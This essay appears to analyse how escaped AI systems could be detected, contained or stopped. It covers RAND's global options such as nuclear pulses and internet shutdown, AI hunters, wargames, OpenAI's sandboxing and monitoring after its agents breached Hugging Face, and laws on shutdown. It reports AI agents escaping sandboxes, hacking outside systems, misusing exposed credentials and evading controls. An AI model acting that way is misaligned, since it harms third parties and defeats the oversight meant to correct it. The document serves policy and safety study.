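Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) considers how to stop an escaped AI once it has been found or searching for it has become pointless. He imagines an AI that has spread around the world or is about to, threatens people on a large scale, and can keep running without anyone to maintain its machines. Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, considered only measures that could have a worldwide effect and that the United States might take alone and at short notice. He told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work.

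The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion sends an electromagnetic pulse towards the ground, where it creates high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The explosions would also have to be spaced out over time, because the atmosphere needs to recover after each one.

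Even then the pulse might not disable the AI's computers. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and large data centres may well have at least that much protection. The power grid is more exposed. Vermeer warns that an AI with shielded machines or good backups could be less badly affected than the people trying to fight it. The attack would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

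Shutting down the internet would interrupt payments, emergency services and the control of power and water systems. Vermeer looked at three ways to do it. The companies at the core of the internet could stop telling other networks how to route traffic to them. The operators of the internet's main address directory, which turns website names into the numbers computers use, could switch it off. Or people could physically disconnect undersea cables and the exchanges where networks meet.

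The directory is the easiest of these for the United States to reach, since nine of its twelve operators are based there and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many computers store their own copies of the directory's entries, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after a shutdown. A capable AI could also bypass the directory by using the numbers directly. Stopping the routing would require control of many companies outside the United States. Physical disconnection would involve over a thousand exchanges and hundreds of cables, although disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

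| Measure | What it would reach | Collateral damage | RAND's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pulse | Exposed electronics and power lines under each explosion | Enormous, with a risk of nuclear war | May not be viable |
| Stopping the routing of traffic | Nearly the whole internet, if almost all the core companies took part | Severe | Very hard, and a capable AI might find other routes |
| Switching off the address directory | Most use of the internet by name, after about a day | Severe | More practical, but a capable AI might not need the directory |
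| Disconnecting exchanges and cables | Most high-capacity links, never all of them | Severe, with some regions possibly cut off | Probably infeasible, and would slow traffic without stopping it |
| AI tools that spread and fight the rogue AI | Any machine the tools could enter | Less than the others, unless the tools got out of control | More likely to work, but highly speculative |

The shutdown methods make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and coordinate, but they don't remove it from any computer. An AI that had taken its weights with it could keep running wherever it was, and people would have to hunt down the copies without the internet. A shutdown might therefore slow the defenders about as much as the AI.

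Vermeer suggests that governments might combine the measures by using AI tools first, then restricting the internet to stop new copies from spreading, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. He thinks even this might fail. He concludes that governments should plan together in advance so that they can act locally and quickly, and that preventing such a crisis is extremely important when there is no good way to end it. This is a strong argument for sealing the kind of AI he imagines, but a weaker one for sealing today's models, which depend on people to keep their hardware running.

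### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of AI tool. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the machines the rogue AI was targeting and use up the computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would enter infected machines and remove the rogue AI. The hunter/killer would have a large advantage because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could steal.

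An AI capable of hunting down and stopping an escaped AI might need the same independence that made the escaped one dangerous. It may fail if its makers restrict it heavily, but without those restrictions they may end up with two dangerous AIs.

The Welchia worm is a partial precedent for a hunter/killer AI. Released in August 2003, it removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and tried to install Microsoft's repair, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself. It also acted without the owners' permission, and a hunter/killer AI would face the same objection on every private computer it entered. Its makers would also need some confidence that it could tell a rogue AI from a legitimate one, because otherwise each of the ten thousand false alarms would lead to a wrongful deletion.

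Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, suggested a less drastic version in *Import AI 467* in August 2026. After describing the Toronto worm, he predicted that the internet would resemble an ecology of attacking and defending agents, and that people might have to release their own agents as "white blood cells". These defenders would run all the time, so their makers could find faults before an emergency. But this would also put many capable agents on the open internet, which is what people who want AI sealed off are trying to prevent.

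Defensive AI can also stay inside one network, with the owner's consent. Hugging Face used one model to sort its alerts and another to investigate the July break-in, both inside its own network. This approach already works and avoids most of the objections to hunters. But it protects only those who install it, which leaves out neglected machines like those where old worms survived for years.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks forecasts of disaster tend to overlook how defences will improve. His essay *My response to AI 2027* (2025) addresses *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI development runs out of control. He objects that one side gains extraordinary powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though the scenario expects cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. This is a good objection to any argument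 that pits a future AI against today's security teams. But it leaves open who will get the better tools first, and whether the owner of an old office server will ever install them.

### What a game in Washington can show

In the Washington exercise, which was based on *AI 2027*, the players' international shutdown came too late to catch the last copy of the rogue AI. It also switched off the AI systems that might have been able to compete with the rogue one. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, written by one of the players, lists this among the things that didn't help.

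The defeat was the players' own judgment. When they discussed their position at the end of the game, they largely agreed that the hidden AI would probably find some way to expand its power, perhaps by hacking, manipulating people, or doing something they would never think of, but they didn't play that part out. They may have been right about a superintelligence, but the game assumed that the AI was superintelligent and that it had a place to hide. The same writer says that current agents aren't clever enough to stop people from unplugging them.

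In another game based on *AI 2027*, played by about a dozen people around a table, a dice roll decided the AI's character. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, written by the person who played the AI, describes it as not evil but willing to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. A different roll would have given the humans a friendlier opponent, so the outcome of one such game is not evidence about how likely a real AI is to behave that way.

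Games are better at showing how people behave. A War on the Rocks article (2026) about using language models as players in nuclear war games describes wargaming as a way to study human thinking under strategic conditions. In the Washington exercise, experienced people needed months to act together even though they had as clear a warning as anyone could hope for, and one of their first moves disarmed their own side. Both mistakes are easy to imagine in a real crisis, and governments could prepare for them.

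In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, players acted as senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was behind the attack, because the answer would shape how other countries responded. Hugging Face had this problem on a small scale in July, when it could tell that its intruders were AI agents but not whose they were. A government in the same position might blame a rival country for an attack that nobody ordered.

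### Are RAND's safeguards too weak, or its remedies too strong?

RAND has also published a more hopeful paper, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* It suggests that defenders could protect important systems even from a superintelligence, using air gaps, shielded rooms, limits on how fast data can move, and encryption. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, argues that people of ordinary intelligence have already got past these safeguards. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, for example, and attackers can get around good encryption by persuading someone to hand over the key.

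The criticism is partly fair, because a safeguard that a few talented humans have beaten can't be relied on against something much cleverer. But Stuxnet took years of work and needed people to carry it in, so it is poor evidence that an air gap would do nothing against the models of 2026. The reply's other objections are that the plan needs repeated security reviews, which may take years and so come too late if AI improves quickly, and that far too many things would need protecting.

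It does endorse one of RAND's ideas, requiring several people to act together to bypass a control. If an AI had an independent 10% chance of persuading each of three guards, its chance of persuading all three would be one in a thousand. The guards' decisions probably wouldn't be independent, since an argument that persuades one guard may persuade the others, but three guards would still be harder to persuade than one.

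None of this weakens Vermeer's study, which is separate and pessimistic about technical remedies. A better objection to his list is that stopping an early escaped AI would not require anything like those measures. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI stopped the agents without anyone shutting down the internet. A cloud company could stop a copy on a rented server by closing the account, and an internet provider could quarantine a household whose TV box was spreading a model.

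Vermeer would probably agree. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, because he was looking for a worldwide effect. He says local measures would be better wherever a worldwide effect isn't needed and people know where the targets are. His pessimistic conclusion is therefore about the late stage of an escape, when ordinary measures have already failed, and it is a mistake to cite it as proof that no escaped AI could be stopped.

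However, the cheap measures work only if someone detects the escaped AI. A cloud company, for example, can close the AI's account only if it knows the AI is using it. Whether sealing off the models of 2026 is an overreaction therefore depends heavily on detection, for which there is the least evidence.

### An experiment with planted copies

Researchers could directly measure how well defenders detect an escaped AI by hiding harmless copies of one in the networks of organisations that had agreed to take part, without telling the defenders when or where. Companies already test their security in a similar way by hiring people to attempt unannounced break-ins.

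Each copy could be a small open-weight model with agent software that did some pointless but realistic work. It would be unable to read the organisation's files or spread to other machines, and it would switch itself off on a fixed date. A hidden mark would let the researchers prove it was theirs. One or two senior people in each organisation would know about the trial, so they could step in before anybody called the police or shut down a hospital's computers.

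The researchers would vary how conspicuous the copies were. Some might download their weights in an hour and run a processor at full power, while others might spread the download over a month and run only at night. The researchers should also plant some ordinary unwanted programs to see whether an AI is any harder to spot. They should count false alarms too, because otherwise the defenders could get a perfect score by reporting everything.

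After several months, the researchers would tell the defenders that at least one copy was present and ask them to remove everything. This would test the defenders' ability to investigate separately from their ability to notice a copy without being told. METR's work inside the AI companies suggests that the results of the two tests could be very different. The argument about a single survivor depends on whether the clean-up removes every copy.

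The trial would have to be long and fairly large. A one-month trial could not distinguish defenders who take four months to notice a copy from defenders who never notice. If the defenders found every copy in a trial of 60, their true miss rate could still be as high as 5%. To show with similar confidence that they miss fewer than 1%, they would have to find every copy in a trial of about 300.

Even a good result would have limits. Organisations that volunteer probably have better security than most, and their staff may search harder if they hear that a trial is coming. The copies would hide only as well as the researchers designed them to, whereas a real escaped AI might adapt. Household devices would need a separate trial, perhaps through an internet provider whose customers had agreed to it. But if well-run companies overlooked conspicuous copies for months, that would be strong evidence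 against the claim that somebody would notice.

For future work, Bollinger and colleagues propose a related experiment in which autonomous agents are released in controlled environments to see which of the paper's signs appear. Neither they nor Vermeer reports that anyone has run the planted-copy experiment. David Rein came fairly close during three weeks at Anthropic, when he tested the company's monitoring by playing a model that had turned against it. But he was a person, the company was an AI developer that expected trouble from its models, and he left no copies for anyone to find.

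## How far developers and lawmakers have gone in sealing AI off, and what it costs

Nobody has measured how well defenders would find an escaped AI, so it matters a great deal whether developers can prevent an escape. OpenAI has isolated its AI much more tightly since its agents broke into Hugging Face, and has given some idea of the cost. Lawmakers have focused more on accident reports and the power to switch a model off.

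### OpenAI's research after the breach

On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, it began restricting jobs in its research sandboxes, such as training runs and rounds of tests. At first it denied outbound access to all of them. It also blocked the package service the agents had used to get out, and later removed it. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research prototype and the models derived from it.

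OpenAI then restored access one workload at a time. Under the rules it described in August, a high-risk workload can't reach the internet directly or through another service, though it may get stored copies of web pages if it needs them. Other research workloads may fetch live pages, but only case by case. Each high-risk workload also has two separate layers of network controls, so an agent that gets past one still faces the other.

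OpenAI combines isolation with monitoring software that checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A rule like this might well have prevented the breach, because staff let the hacking test continue after an alert in June.

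OpenAI is also changing what it rewards in training. Sealing an environment can make a task impossible, and in May an agent given such a task tried to get past the restrictions. The company now wants to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. This may be as important as a stronger barrier, but developers that seal off their models should also check that the tasks they set can still be done offline.

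Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI, thought the measures were "probably enough to prevent the current generation of agents from causing harm" if OpenAI implemented them well. He cautioned that the key question is how OpenAI will keep pace as models improve, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Its defences could improve along with its models, but the company would have to trust some of its models to report on others.

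### What the restrictions cost OpenAI

Meeting the new standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", OpenAI wrote on 18 August. It didn't give a total, but it did give some details:

- It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.
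- Many workloads involving Astra had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments. Safety research moved first.
- Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company with 1,000 chips doing such work would need about 200 more to watch them.

The two-week pause was probably the smaller part of the delay. METR has found that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, losing two weeks of progress would make those tasks about 8% shorter. The hold on the largest run lasted longer, and OpenAI also delayed Astra's release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

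Some of this went not to sealing but to monitoring and to gathering more evidence that the models behave as intended, both of which OpenAI would want even if its models were completely offline. METR's work on rogue deployments is a good reason to keep monitoring models that are sealed off.

A company that slows down alone also risks falling behind its rivals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that it was important to build tools for coordinating such slowdowns between companies and countries, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

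### Company rules on self-replication

Even before the breach, the leading companies had published policies that call for stronger safeguards on models with dangerous abilities. Self-replication used to count as one of those abilities, but both OpenAI and Anthropic gave it less weight as their models got better at it.

| Date | Policy | Treatment of self-replication |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Triggers stronger safeguards |
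| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | A checkpoint that does not by itself require those safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Moved to a research category, which does not hold up releases |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | No longer among the thresholds for those safeguards |

The account of Anthropic's changes comes from Palisade's paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Anthropic's version history (2026) confirms the dates but doesn't mention self-replication or explain why the company dropped it. The next three updates, the last in May 2026, changed other things, such as the threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

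*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 version, identified a change that matters more for sealing. The first policy was about "containment", which covered both theft of a model and a model copying itself out. The critique complained that the 2024 version was only about security against theft.

Anthropic justified the 2026 rewrite in general terms, arguing that some of its commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. Otherwise it might fall behind, which it thought would be bad for safety. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place, but did not lower any protection it already had. An April update clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, though this is a weaker constraint than the promise it dropped.

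OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked" categories of ability, covering biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified them. OpenAI moved self-replication out of the tracked categories because it thought its account of how that ability could cause severe harm was not yet mature enough.

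OpenAI's framework tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. People who disagree about sealing AI off are debating a similar question, whether anyone could remove an escaped AI. OpenAI left that question to further research and said it might start tracking self-replication later.

The change has mattered less than it might seem, because an AI that hacks its way out also counts as a hacking risk. OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of preliminary evidence of Critical hacking ability. The same document had warned in April 2025 that a model able to bypass its sandbox or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk, and agents got past a sandbox fifteen months later.

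However, a threshold for hacking would miss an AI that spread without hacking much. It might pay for servers with money it earned, as in METR's 2024 scenario, or move between unsecured household devices. Those abilities have also improved. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month Anthropic removed self-replication from its thresholds, was the first Claude model to succeed in most of its runs in Palisade's copying test.

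### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down completely. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them the year before.

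Companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about them. These would include a model sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring or gaining access to its own weights without permission. If the department decided that such an incident had occurred, it could order the company to act, including by shutting the model down. The company could appeal, but asking the department to reconsider would not suspend the order. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

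The government has already had Anthropic's two most powerful models taken offline without such a law. The Commerce Department issued an export control order on 12 June because of the models' hacking ability. Lieu, in *AI already too powerful*, objected that the government had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument" and could only do nothing or force a worldwide shutdown. The bill would add options between these, such as slowing a model down or disabling one ability.

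Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason for their bill, and *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) said the bill addressed the problems the breach had caused. But the bill might not have applied to the breach, which began in a test, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also points out that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. The draft's date, 13 July, explains the mismatch, since Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days later, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes.

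The department could argue that a test is no longer structured once the agents have left the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which would help that argument, but it doesn't define other "structured testing." Congress could easily fix this by covering any incident that affects somebody else's computers.

Reporting would also be slow. OpenAI recognised the agents as its own on 20 July, so even if the bill had applied, the company could lawfully have waited until 4 August to report them, about three weeks after Hugging Face shut them out.

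The bill would require that a model can be shut down, but not that it be sealed off. A company can't shut down a copy that has left its computers, so the ability to shut a model down depends on keeping it there, which sealing is meant to do. Sealing also depends to some extent on being able to shut the model down, because a developer that finds a hole in the seal needs to stop whatever is trying to get through it.

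At the end of November, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Among other risks, the plan must cover a model evading its developer's control, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models. Developers choose their own protections, and the law does not require isolation.

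SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the July breach caused neither. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. It might have applied to some of the agents' behaviour, though it exempts tests designed to bring out such deception.

Congress could override parts of state laws like this one. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival to Lieu's approach, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as risk transparency and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal rules, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no bill text had followed.

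The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring a seal. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess the risk of loss of control, defined as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Self-replication is one possible cause, and a developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) uses the same wording. The code's security measures include sandboxes around models, partly to stop them from copying themselves out. A sandbox, which OpenAI had in place in July, is a much weaker requirement than an air gap.

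The European code may have indirectly brought self-replication back into company rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has the same four risk categories as the code, including loss of control. OpenAI's older framework is also due for revision, so the company may treat self-replication more strictly.

### The open-weight objection

Critics can argue that sealing off one company's models is pointless when open-weight models, which nobody can seal, are only months behind. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to soon have abilities comparable to those of its July agents.

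The laboratory tests support the objection. In Palisade's tests, a small open-weight model did as well as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released at most about two months before Palisade published. The Toronto worm also ran on an open-weight model. If the worry is that some AI will spread from computer to computer, sealing off the best closed models won't prevent that for long.

The reply is that the strongest models can do things the others can't yet. GPT-6 Astra broke into the UK institute's hardest test network, which GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model only months earlier, had failed to break into. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also came from a closed developer. Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC in August that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies without permission, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

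Developers also work on a scale that few users of open-weight models could afford. Even if only a small fraction of the agents in a large test misbehave, hundreds of them may work together, as they did in July. Sealing off the test protects outsiders from those agents, regardless of what other people do with open-weight models.

The reply is stronger in the short run than in the long run. If open-weight models catch up in six months, sealing a new model delays the wider spread of its abilities by at most six months. The delay helps if defenders use it, for example by having the sealed model look for flaws in common software so that companies can fix them. It does much less to protect a TV box whose owner will never install the fix. Sealing also does nothing to stop someone from deliberately releasing a worm that runs on an open-weight model, so governments would need other defences.

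Anthropic raises the same objection about competition between companies in its argument for matching commitments. The argument is reasonable against a long pause by one company, but weaker against sealing off tests, because a developer can keep training and testing in a sealed environment, and an accident at one company harms outsiders whether or not its rivals are careful.

### Sealing high-risk tests or everything

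How much a developer loses by sealing AI off depends heavily on what it seals. It would lose the most by keeping finished agents off the web. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, explains that organisations already use agents to deal with customers and write software, and that some agents interact with unknown parties on the open internet. The study warns that an organisation's control weakens as its agents move from its own systems to shared ones and then to the open internet. For products, narrower limits are more practical than a complete seal. For example, a company could let an agent that handles invoices contact only the company's suppliers and bank.

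A developer gives up less by sealing a model off during research. The model can learn a great deal from a stored copy of the web, but it won't encounter confusing replies, rejected payments or attempts to trick it there. A model that behaves well in a sealed test may therefore behave differently with real websites and strangers. It might also infer from the missing connections that it is being tested. OpenAI's framework lists the related danger that a model may perform differently in safety tests than in real conditions.

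Developers can reduce this problem by building imitation websites for sealed tests, then giving a model that passes live access in small steps. They would still miss some behaviour that appears only in real use. But unsealed tests aren't necessarily realistic either, because developers may run them without the safeguards their public products have.

A less disruptive policy is to seal only tests that look dangerous, such as those of hacking skill, so that most research can keep live access. But somebody has to recognise the dangerous work in advance. In May, OpenAI's agents took the first steps that led to their message board and the internet during ordinary training tasks. One was filling in a spreadsheet and another needed a protein database. A rule that applied only to hacking tests would not have covered either task.

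Live web access didn't keep agents within bounds either. The day after the second agent asked for its missing file, another agent in the same experiment, this one with web access, needed the same file. When ordinary searches failed, it used an exposed login key to look for the file on Hugging Face.

Even a good sorting process will misclassify some workloads. If a company runs 500 risky workloads and its reviewers miss 2% of them, ten will run with more access than they should. An agent in a sealed test may also escape through a service that the test shares with unsealed work.

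Restricting internet access by model is safer than restricting it by task. A developer would seal off all training and early testing of its most capable models and give older and weaker models more access. It would lose some realism and speed, but its staff would no longer have to guess which routine tasks might lead to a break-in. OpenAI's August rules combined the two approaches, with the strictest protection for all Astra work and for hacking-related work on any model. Its October decision to take the training of its most advanced models offline covers every task.
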